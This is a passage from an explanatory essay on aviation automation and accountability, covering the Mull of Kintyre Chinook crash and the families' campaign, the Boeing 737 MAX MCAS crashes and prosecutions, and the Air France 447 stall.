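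Boscombe Down's role was only advisory. On 9 November 1993 Sir Donald Spiers, the official with authority to release military aircraft, issued an interim release, and the RAF's own release followed shortly after. Both included the limits the testers had recommended to reduce what they called an "unquantifiable risk". Crews had to test the engines' overspeed protection before flight, and land as soon as possible if an engine switched to its backup lane or behaved strangely. The HC-2 could weigh no more than 18 tonnes, against a design limit of 24.5, so that it could still land safely on one engine. The release also warned that an "Engine Fail" light might be false, in which case it should go out after 12 seconds.

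These limits were sensible, but they mostly dealt with the consequences of a failure. Flying lighter helps a crew who have lost one engine, but does not make the loss less likely. It helps much less if both engines fail together, and two engines running the same software can have the same fault.

*Chinook crash* gives the text of a letter that staff at Boscombe Down wrote to the ministry's project manager on the day of the crash about the "current safety of continued HC2 trials flying". West Coast Today's *‘Meet us and listen’* reports that a 2026 High Court judgment recorded a communication from them that day stating "in strong terms that the HC2 should not be flown". Staff at Boscombe Down had suspended their own test flights, but the RAF was carrying passengers in the same type of aircraft.

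Philip and colleagues did not think this was a contradiction, because test crews explore the edges of what an aircraft can do, whereas squadrons stay within limits already cleared. In their view, a pause in testing therefore left the existing clearances valid. That is a good answer if the testers were worried about heavier loads or colder air, but a poor one if they were worried about engines that misbehaved for unknown reasons, which could happen on any flight. The review mentions "a lack of understanding of the cause of these malfunctions", in a passage quoted by the Chinook Justice Campaign. However, Boscombe Down accepted the manufacturers' explanations and resumed flying that October without asking for any new limits.

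The evidence is strong that nobody had shown the software to be fit when the RAF began to use it. The Public Accounts Committee agreed in 2000, criticising the lack of independent verification and calling the ministry's assurances unconvincing. The ministry replied that the aircraft had arrived on time, under budget and with more capability than the RAF had asked for, but none of this shows whether the code was safe. It also defended its verification process and the use of a restricted release. The Commons Defence Committee had given it some support two years earlier, finding the fleet reasonably safe and reliable and concluding that the software's missing final approval raised no safety-critical questions.

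The Chinook's later safety record also supports the ministry's case, but less than it might seem, because the manufacturer updated the software before the HC-2 received its full release in 1998. Software may work even if nobody has shown that it is fit for use. A later section discusses how much testing would settle the question.

### The last twenty seconds

ZD576 had reached Northern Ireland two days before the crash and had flown only 57 hours since its upgrade. According to Computer Weekly, one of its pilots had asked for an older Chinook without FADEC but could not get one. Flight Lieutenants Jonathan Tapper, the captain, and Richard Cook were taking 25 members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community to a conference near Inverness. The pilots planned to fly low and navigate by sight. If they lost sight of the ground, the rules required them to turn away from high terrain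 and climb as fast as possible to a safe altitude, which was 2,400 feet near the Mull.

A yachtsman saw the helicopter flying steadily below the cloud, at perhaps 200 to 400 feet, about two nautical miles from the Mull's lighthouse. Cloud hid the land above about 250 feet. When the helicopter was somewhat less than a mile from the lighthouse, one of the crew selected the next waypoint in the navigation computer, which would have indicated a slight left turn. The aircraft kept going towards the hill and hit the slope at 810 feet, 0.95 nautical miles from where the crew had changed the waypoint. At its recorded ground speed of 174 knots, it covered that distance in about 20 seconds.

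Shortly before impact, the Chinook was climbing at about 1,000 feet a minute. At 174 knots, it gained roughly 345 feet per nautical mile. From its last recorded height before then, about 470 feet, it would have needed 2.7 nautical miles to reach the height of the 1,404-foot summit. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the crew had probably chosen this inadequate rate of climb. The commander of the Chinook's home base disagreed, saying that such a climb was unrecognisable as a Chinook technique and went against the crew's training.

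The aircraft had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and fire had damaged most of the wreckage. Mr Cable, the civilian investigator who examined the wreckage, called the evidence "remarkably thin". He found that both engines had been working normally at the time of the accident. He found no malfunction that could have contributed to the accident, except possibly a radar altimeter fault. But he could not rule out a jam in the flight controls or verify that the aircraft had been serviceable before impact.

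This makes it unlikely that FADEC caused the crash by cutting or surging the power. The crew made no emergency call, and they would probably not have changed a waypoint while struggling with an engine. The Register's *Please shut up about the Mull of Kintyre Chinook crash* (2010) argued that the helicopter was much more likely to have come out of cloud seconds from the hill than to have suffered an engine-control fault at just that moment.

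Software could still have contributed to the crash without leaving evidence in the engines. If a false "Engine Fail" light had come on, the crew might have looked at their instruments for the 12 seconds the light was expected to last. In that time the helicopter would have covered about 1,070 of its last 1,760 metres. No evidence shows that this happened. The engines' normal state at impact doesn't rule it out, though a voice recorder might have. The most likely explanation is still that the pilots flew a working aircraft into high ground, for reasons nobody knows.

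### "Absolutely no doubt whatsoever"

The board of inquiry reported in February 1995 and found neither pilot negligent. Its report then went up the chain of command, where Air Vice-Marshal John Day concluded that both pilots had been "negligent to a gross degree" because they had flown fast and low towards cloud-covered high ground instead of turning away or climbing. Air Chief Marshal William Wratten agreed.

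RAF rules allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". A working party secured that rule in 1983, after hearing that pilots were staying too long in failing aircraft, trying to fix them, because they expected to be blamed if they ejected. It had also wanted to take investigations away from the commanders responsible for the flights, but the RAF commands opposed this. The strict standard partly made up for leaving investigations with those commanders, because dead pilots, unlike survivors, could not call evidence or question witnesses.

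The ministry later argued that the rule meant no honest or genuine doubt, and that an implausible theory without evidence did not count. Campaigners for the pilots replied that it meant no doubt at all. Philip and colleagues agreed with the campaigners, holding that even a speculative doubt could be enough to prevent a finding against the pilots, and that an officer's own certainty did not justify one. The ministry's reading is closer to how people normally weigh evidence, but the rule's wording was much stricter than the criminal standard of reasonable doubt.

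The ministry's best argument was that the pilots should have slowed, turned or climbed before they reached the coast, so a later fault would not excuse them. This is unpersuasive because nobody knows what the pilots could see or whether they were free to turn. Philip and colleagues found that both the shape of the cloud and the visibility from the cockpit were uncertain.

| Year | Inquiry | Conclusion | Ministry's response |
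|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Fatal Accident Inquiry, the Scottish equivalent of an inquest | Could not establish the cause even on the balance of probabilities | No new evidence had emerged |
| 1998 | Commons Defence Committee | Took no position on the cause | Boscombe Down and other experts were advising on the software |
| 2000 | Public Accounts Committee | Acceptance of the HC-2 was flawed and the negligence finding unjustified | Rejected both conclusions |
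| 2002 | House of Lords select committee | The air marshals' finding was unjustified | The facts pointed "compellingly" to pilots in control flying into the ground |
| 2011 | Lord Philip's review | The finding should be set aside | Accepted |

The Lords committee had evidence that the air marshals had not seen, including testimony from Robert Burke, formerly the test pilot at the Chinooks' home base. Computer Weekly's *Chinook ZD576* gives his account of FADEC. But the finding could be challenged without proving a software fault. Cable had stated that he could not verify the aircraft's condition, and Philip and colleagues criticised Day for substituting his own judgement. Both air marshals had also declined to consider why experienced pilots would act against their training, and in effect presumed negligence where evidence was missing.

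The ministry twice resolved uncertainty in its own favour. It released the aircraft even though its testers could not verify the software, and after the crash it blamed the pilots when the investigator could not confirm that the aircraft had been working properly. An operator should have to show that an aircraft is fit before it carries passengers, and anyone who blames its dead pilots should have to show that they were at fault. The ministry's failure to show that the aircraft was fit does not prove that software caused the crash. The pilots would be in a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for people blamed for automation they barely controlled, only if the software had contributed.

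In 1997, partly because of this case, defence ministers stopped boards of inquiry from attributing blame for deaths. In 2011 the Defence Secretary, Liam Fox, accepted the review's recommendation and apologised to the pilots' families. He told the Commons that those alleging a long-running cover-up of technical faults "will find no support here", according to Parallel Parliament (2011), a website that republishes debates.

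### The families' campaign, 2025 and 2026

Fox has since changed his mind. He now believes he may have been misled about the helicopter's airworthiness, according to West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on*, and two members of Philip's panel also support a further investigation. The Chinook Justice Campaign, which represents relatives of 25 of the dead, wants an inquiry independent of the ministry into why the aircraft was flying at all.

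Some of the evidence is less new than the campaign suggests. The Lords committee's report dealt at length with FADEC, and Philip's panel considered the "positively dangerous" warning. In West Coast Today's *Son of Chinook crash inquiry judge calls for fresh review*, the son of the committee's chairman says the committee lacked important material from Boscombe Down, which may be true of particular documents. The main task of both inquiries was to judge the finding against the pilots. No inquiry has had the specific job of deciding whether ZD576 should have flown.

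The Ministry of Defence refused an independent inquiry, and the campaign asked the High Court for permission to challenge the refusal. The hearing was on 14 July (Butcher, 2026, *Chinook Justice Campaign -v- Secretary of State for Defence*). The ministry argued that the claim was too late and that a new investigation would serve no practical purpose. *Chinook crash legal challenge against MoD thrown out* (Scottish Legal News) reports that Mr Justice Butcher refused permission because the campaign could have brought its claim after the 2011 review. He did not rule on whether the aircraft was airworthy. The families' solicitor told Sky News that they would go to the European Court of Human Rights.

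The ministry has been searching its archives. By 10 July it had recalled about 280 files, and officials asked the families to help identify relevant documents. The campaign says it submitted 335 questions in late 2025. Defence Secretary Wes Streeting was due to answer 20 of them by the end of September, but the campaign was still waiting for the answers on 26 October.

Head Topics' *MoD Faces Data Privacy Complaint Over Chinook Disaster Disclosure* later reported that the answers to those 20 were nearing completion and that Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July, had agreed to meet the families before Christmas. The page summarises a Daily Mail report and calls Burnham the Home Secretary, so its account of the promise is shaky. It mentions no change in the government's refusal to order an independent inquiry.

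## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hidden function and the pilots expected to correct it

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Data from their flight recorders show that an automatic function kept pushing each aircraft's nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. The Chinook that crashed in 1994 had no recorder, so nobody could show whether its software had played a part. The remaining dispute over the 737 MAX crashes is about the pilots, whom Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had expected to correct such a fault, although Boeing's manuals did not describe the function.

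### How MCAS worked

The MAX was the fourth generation of an airliner that dated from 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, which tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing addressed the nose-up tendency with aerodynamic changes and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

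MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle, or trim it, so that they do not have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. They usually do this with electric switches under the thumb. In the aircraft that Boeing first delivered, MCAS worked as follows:

1. It became active when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a set threshold. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.
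2. It moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, for up to about ten seconds.
3. When the reading fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. If a pilot used the thumb switches, it stopped. If the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot let go, it started again.

With a sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS never reached the third step. Each correction by the pilot only delayed the next push by five seconds, and there was no limit on the number of pushes.

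Each push was also large. The first one on the Ethiopian Airlines flight took nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down. Two such pushes in a row would have moved it all the way to zero. In a simulator test in December 2018, the control column became "too heavy" to move after two pushes that nobody countered, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, which relayed a Seattle Times report.

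Boeing originally designed a much weaker version of MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It later extended the system to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned a review by experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessments to match the stronger design.

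The review also found that MCAS was removed from the draft flight crew manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board that set the training requirements was not fully aware of the function. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short. It was selling the MAX as an update that 737 pilots could fly with little extra training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

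### Lion Air: a crew that landed and a crew that did not

On 28 October 2018, mechanics at the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a replacement sensor to a MAX that had been in service for two months. An earlier repair had left the sensor 21 degrees out of alignment, and nobody noticed the error during installation, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

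On the next flight, from Bali to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started at take-off and continued for the whole flight. His airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed with the first officer's, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct both. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The crew countered several pushes with the thumb switches before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost at once, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed.

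This flight is good evidence that pilots could survive the fault, but its crew had advantages. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped them, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. FlightGlobal's *Ill-fated 737 Max crew left unaware* reports that they also knew about the sensor replacement, which Indonesia's investigators thought "may have helped". The investigators called the captain's decision to continue to Jakarta with the stick shaker running "highly unusual". He then reported some of the warnings to the engineers but did not mention the stick shaker or the use of the cutout procedure.

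The next morning the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as flight 610, with 189 people aboard and a crew who knew none of this. The same false reading set off the same alarms. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew extended the flaps, which kept it off for almost two minutes. They had no way of knowing why that helped, and they retracted the flaps again. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew never used the cutout switches. They fully countered all but the last few pushes, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

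KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account, identified nine contributing factors, ranging from the design of MCAS to the missing log entry about the previous flight. According to the extract published by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, one factor was the crew's weaknesses in handling the aircraft, using checklists and communicating, which instructors had already noted in training. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises the report as finding that Boeing was the catalyst but that the crash would not have happened without the other factors.

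On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for pilots who encountered these symptoms. They were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which meant holding the column firmly, turning off the autopilot and automatic throttle, switching off the electric trim with the cutout switches, and trimming by hand. The order did not name MCAS. It mentioned that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the load on the column before switching it off, but it did not warn that trimming by hand might be impossible if they didn't.

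### Ethiopian Airlines: the procedure fails

The procedure was tested in an emergency four months later, on 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa with 157 people aboard. The times below are in UTC and come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Just after take-off the left sensor's reading jumps and soon reaches 74.5 degrees, against about 15 on the right. The stick shaker starts |
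| 05:40:00 | The flaps are up and the autopilot is off. MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS pushes again. The captain trims nose-up for nine seconds and leaves the stabiliser at 2.3 units |
| 05:40:38 | The crew cut out the electric trim |
| 05:41:21 | The speed passes the limit of 340 knots and another alarm sounds |
| 05:41:56 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it is not working |
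| 05:43:11 | Two brief electric trim inputs show that the crew have switched the motor back on |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS pushes for five seconds, to 1.0 unit |
| 05:43:44 | The recording ends at about 500 knots with the nose more than 40 degrees down |

The first officer, who was 25 and had 361 hours of flying experience, suggested the cutout twice, and the crew carried it out 38 seconds after the first push. The next MCAS command had no effect. But the stabiliser was still far more nose-down than the 4.6 units at which the trouble began, and the two men had to pull on their columns with an average force of 94 pounds to keep the aircraft level.

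With the motor disconnected, the pilots could move the stabiliser only with the trim wheels beside their knees, which turn a long screw that tilts it. When the stabiliser is pushing the nose down and the pilots are pulling it up, the air presses hard on the tail, and the pilots have to turn the screw against that load. The load grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so at 365 knots, about the speed of flight 302, it is about 2.1 times what it would be at 250. Manuals for early 737s described a way round this, in which pilots let the nose drop for a moment to ease the load, turned the wheel quickly and then pulled up again. The Ethiopian crew were only about 3,000 feet above the airfield when they tried the wheel, so this would have been frightening to attempt even if they had been taught it.

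The crew were flying too fast because the engines stayed near take-off power. The sensor fault contributed to this too by corrupting the speed calculations, so the automatic throttle received no valid command to reduce power, and the crew received no explicit alert about it. But the runaway-stabiliser procedure calls for pilots to disconnect the automatic throttle, and the crew could have reduced power by hand at any time.

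When the crew switched the motor on again, they had no other way left to move the stabiliser. They could probably have raised the nose by holding the thumb switches down for longer, but they made two short inputs. Five seconds later, MCAS started again.

### The three-second assumption

During certification, Boeing had to rate how dangerous an unintended activation of MCAS would be. It chose "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how reliable the equipment has to be. Under FAA guidance, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophe. The "major" rating allowed Boeing to connect MCAS to a single sensor.

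Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the fault, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and carry out the memorised procedure. It used these assumptions for all its models. KNKT found that they were consistent with FAA guidance but proved incorrect, according to Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

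Boeing did test pilots in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the failed sensor, so the pilots did not face a stick shaker or conflicting speed and altitude readings. HeraldNet's *Safety board* notes that they were also highly trained test pilots. The NTSB's report says Boeing expected crews to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS paused every time the pilots trimmed, so the movement was not continuous.

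The guidance allowed pilots about three seconds to react after recognising a fault. The South China Morning Post reports that both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond. At the rate measured on the Ethiopian flight, the stabiliser moves 0.8 units in three seconds and 2.2 in eight, which is most of a full push. Boeing had some warning that pilots might take longer than the guidance allowed. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

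A crash requires both a false sensor reading and a crew who fail to cope with it. If the false reading occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, and crashes may occur no more than once in a billion hours, crews may fail no more than once in 10,000 times. Boeing was relying on crews to be this reliable, but had never measured whether they were. Three crews are known to have faced the fault, and two of them crashed. If the true failure rate were one in 10,000, the chance of at least two failures among three crews would be about three in 100 million. Three is a tiny sample, and two of the crews flew the same aircraft, but the gap is too wide to be bad luck.

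### Would better pilots have coped?

William Langewiesche, a writer and former professional pilot, thought that they would. In *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?*, published in the New York Times Magazine in September 2019, he treated the MCAS failure as a variant of runaway trim, which every 737 pilot learns to handle. In his view, competent pilots would have trimmed against it, cut out the motor and kept their speed under control. He blamed the crashes largely on a decline in airmanship, particularly at fast-growing airlines that taught pilots procedures by rote and gave them little practice in flying by hand. (The loss of manual skill is a real problem, and the crash of Air France 447 shows it better than these two do.)

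The recordings support part of this. The Lion Air crew countered about 20 pushes, keeping control for several minutes with the thumb switches. The Ethiopian crew left the power high and cut out the trim before they had relieved the load on the column. The American investigators, the NTSB (2022), agreed that the crew's actions mattered, and took what they called the "unusual step" of publishing their comments themselves after the Ethiopian report omitted them. They accepted that MCAS was part of the probable cause but said that a crew who managed the event properly, under the procedures of the time, could have recovered. French investigators made similar criticisms, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing and called the dive "unrecoverable", which is hard to accept for the first minutes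 of the flight.

Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, answered Langewiesche in a letter to the magazine. He agreed that pilots must master their aircraft. But he had flown both accident sequences in a MAX simulator, and he thought it wrong to blame the crews for failing to make up for a deadly design. He wrote that the emergencies began as a confusing problem with airspeed and altitude rather than a recognisable runaway stabiliser, and that this hid what MCAS was doing.

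Sullenberger's argument is stronger. The NTSB's 2019 report confirms that the same false reading that triggered MCAS also produced the stick shaker and the conflicting speeds and altitudes, all before MCAS had moved anything. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected, but stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions (AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*). Sullenberger's argument is compatible with the NTSB's later view that a crew could have recovered, because an emergency that a good crew can survive on a good day may still be far too dangerous to build into an airliner.

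The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains how the FAA came to certify the design. Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, and the documents describing it were so fragmented that the reviewers had trouble judging whether it complied with the rules. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently and had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing staff, some of whom reportedly worked under "undue pressures". The reviewers wanted manufacturers to remove hazards through design and rely as little as possible on pilots to rescue the aircraft.

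Langewiesche's evidence of poor training also counts against Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. If pilots at fast-growing airlines were as weak as he believed, Boeing should have known, because it was selling those airlines the aircraft.

### Grounding and redesign

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA kept the MAX flying and relied on the revised instructions to pilots. In the terms of the Patriot dispute, it changed the doctrine and left the automation on. The agency's own risk analysis, which Congress made public a year later, estimated that without a software fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA accepted that risk for the months that Boeing said it needed to change the software.

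The second crash happened before the fix was in place. China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA was still saying that day that it saw no basis for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March.

A rough calculation suggests that the first regulators to ground the MAX were right not to wait for proof. The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. If the MAX had made about half a million flights by then, an aircraft of ordinary safety would have had only a 1 or 2 percent chance of crashing at least twice. The two flights had also climbed and dived in similar ways soon after take-off. Grounding a safe aircraft would have meant lost money and inconvenience, but passengers could have travelled on other aircraft, whereas a commander who switches off a Patriot battery during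 a missile attack has no substitute for it.

Regulators had to ground the MAX because airlines could not simply disable MCAS. The FAA had certified the aircraft's handling with MCAS active, and the cutout switches that stopped MCAS also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. On the previous generation of 737s, one of the two switches stopped only the automatic trim.

The FAA lifted its grounding of the 737 MAX in November 2020, after 20 months. Its preliminary summary of the review, FAA (2021), lists the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* describes the first three changes in the table, which Boeing made to MCAS. The other changes come from the FAA's conditions for return to service.

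| Fault | Required change |
|---|---|
| MCAS trusted one sensor | It compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree |
| It pushed repeatedly | A false reading can activate it only once |
| It could overpower the pilots | A limit on its movement lets pilots override it with the column |
| Many aircraft did not show that the sensors disagreed | Every aircraft has a working alert |
| Pilots knew nothing of MCAS | New checklists, and simulator training before pilots fly the MAX |

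Airlines also had to reroute some of the wiring to the stabiliser, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. European regulators went further and allowed crews to silence a stick shaker that is clearly giving a false warning.

Most of these changes leave less for the pilots to do. The simulator training is a change of doctrine, and the change Boeing had most wanted to avoid.

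### Boeing in court

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws.

Prosecutors then charged one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual. In 2016, after learning that MCAS now worked at low speeds, he had messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that the government was making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury deliberated for less than two hours before acquitting him of all four charges of wire fraud. The message was stronger evidence that the FAA had been misinformed than that Forkner had intended to deceive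 it.

The case against the company lasted longer, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026) recounts. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. In May 2025 the Justice Department offered a new deal that dropped the charge, arguing that a jury might acquit Boeing. O'Connor approved it that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse, although he said it "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

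Under the deal, which ended the fraud prosecution before trial, Boeing pays a fine of $243.6 million, spends $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, and adds $444.5 million to a fund for the victims' families, or about $1.3 million for each person killed. Thirty-one families asked the appeals court in New Orleans to revive the prosecution, while Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the deal (Yamat, in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*). The court turned the 31 families down in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case, holding that it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

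Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, so civil juries hearing claims for damages over it decide only how much the company pays. By mid-August 2026 a federal jury in Illinois had awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer (Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). It was the third such trial over flight 302 (Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*). By late July an appeals court had ruled that investors who accuse Boeing of concealing the MAX's safety problems could not yet sue as a class, because neither they nor the lower court had met the legal standard for certifying one (Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*).

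## Air France 447: when the autopilot hands back control

Like the redesigned MCAS, the autopilot of the Airbus A330 switches itself off when its sensors disagree. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its three speed measurements stopped agreeing and the autopilot disconnected. The engines and flight controls still worked, but in little more than a minute the pilots had stalled the aircraft. It fell into the sea, killing all 228 people aboard.

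### Three probes in the same cloud

An airliner's speed is calculated from two pressures. Forward-facing tubes called pitot probes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the static pressure, which does not depend on speed. The ratio of probe pressure to static pressure is (1 + 0.2M²)^3.5, where M is the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. The probe pressure is 52 percent above the static pressure when M is 0.8, about the speed at which flight 447 was cruising, but only 6 percent above it when M is 0.3. A blocked probe can measure too little pressure, which makes the calculated speed too low.

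*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the probes. Each probe has a heater, but crystals can enter faster than the heater can clear them. Such blockages usually last a minute or two. In the report's example, a false drop from Mach 0.8 to Mach 0.3 cuts the displayed speed from 272 knots to 97. It also lowers the displayed altitude by about 300 feet, because the computers use the speed to correct the altitude. A pilot who noticed this false loss of height might well have pulled the nose up to regain it.

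The three probes feed three separate computers. If one speed is badly wrong, the system rejects it and uses the other two. This works well when one probe fails, but one cloud can block all three, and then there may be no two readings that agree. The autopilot needs at least two valid sets of data, so it disconnected. The automatic thrust control also disconnected, leaving the thrust locked at its last setting.

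The flight controls changed too. An A330 pilot moves a sidestick, and computers translate its signals into movements of the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, so the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the measured airspeeds disagree too much, or the accepted airspeed falls by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to alternate law. This removes the limit and leaves a stall warning, so a pilot who had flown for years under normal law now had to avoid a stall himself.

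### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier. The 32-year-old copilot in the right-hand seat was flying the aircraft and standing in for the captain. A more experienced copilot, aged 37, was monitoring from the left-hand seat. They expected turbulence, and the pilot flying had said at about 02:00 that they couldn't climb much because the air was too warm. The times below are in UTC and come from the BEA.

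| Time | Altitude (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 35,000 | The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft rolls right. The flying pilot moves the stick left and back. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 02:10:16 | Climbing | The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds". The nose rises to 11 degrees, from about 2.5 in the cruise |
| 02:10:36 | About 37,000 | The left-hand speed display recovers after 29 seconds and shows 223 knots |
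| 02:10:51 | Climbing | The stall warning starts again and continues. The flying pilot selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| Soon after 02:11 | About 38,000 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, with an angle of attack of 16 degrees |
| 02:11:42 | About 35,000 | The captain returns. The stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 02:12:17 | Falling | The flying pilot pushes the nose down and the stall warning returns |
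| 02:13:32 | About 10,000 | The flying pilot calls out the altitude. Both copilots soon move their sticks at once |
| 02:14:28 | 0 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up |

The pilots could probably have survived the original fault by doing almost nothing. If they had kept the nose at about 2.5 degrees and left the thrust alone, the aircraft would have stayed near its normal speed and height until the probes cleared. Instead, the aircraft climbed and lost about 50 knots in half a minute. The flying pilot may have lacked a valid speed reading for longer than his colleague, since his own display seems to have recovered only after 02:11.

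The computers might even have held the nose steady themselves, because the instruments that measure pitch do not rely on the Pitot probes. Holding the last safe attitude for a minute would have been a modest form of the automatic response Bainbridge wanted for sudden failures. The designers would have had to make sure that, unlike MCAS, it stopped when it should.

### A warning that rewarded the wrong action

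The A330's stall warning depends on the angle of attack, which the pilots could not see on their displays. At cruising speed and altitude, an increase of only about 1.5 degrees in that angle triggers the warning. A small pull back on the stick could therefore explain the first two brief warnings, but a crew whose speed displays had just failed could easily have taken them for another false reading.

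If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the stall warning. The sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable angle, and the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. An A330 moving that slowly is normally on the ground. But flight 447 was falling with its nose up, so much of the air was coming from below and the forward-facing probes caught little of it. The measured speeds dropped below the cut-off even though the aircraft was deep in a stall. By the time it hit the water, it was moving downwards and forwards at roughly equal speeds, each a little over 100 knots.

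At about 02:12:17 the flying pilot pushed the nose down, which is the correct response to a stall. The angle of attack fell, the speed readings became valid, and the stall warning, which had stopped after he pulled up, started again. A pilot who did not know about the cut-off could reasonably have concluded that pushing the nose down was making things worse.

This helps to explain why nobody corrected the mistake later, but it does not explain the first minute, when the warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break and the pilot kept pulling back. According to *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the Paris Court of Appeal's summary of its findings, experts thought the aircraft could still have recovered at 35,000 feet. The captain came back at about that height, just as the warning stopped.

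### Three trained pilots

The crew's expertise did not prevent the crash. The three pilots had 20,471 flying hours between them, and all had practised for unreliable speed readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. The BEA lists six events that led to the crash, and five are things the crew did or failed to do, including failing to connect the lost speeds with the right procedure and failing to recognise the stall.

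The flying pilot's poor handling is one explanation for the accident, but he lost the aircraft after he had regained some control. He had raised the nose much too far and moved the stick almost from stop to stop to control the roll. This resembles Bainbridge's out-of-practice operator, whose corrections overshoot, though alternate law had also changed how the aircraft rolled. By 02:10:49 he had the roll under control and the nose down to about 6 degrees. Then the stall warning sounded, and he chose full thrust and more nose-up. The engines have thrust to spare near the ground, but they had very little at almost 38,000 feet, which was why the crew had decided earlier that they could not climb.

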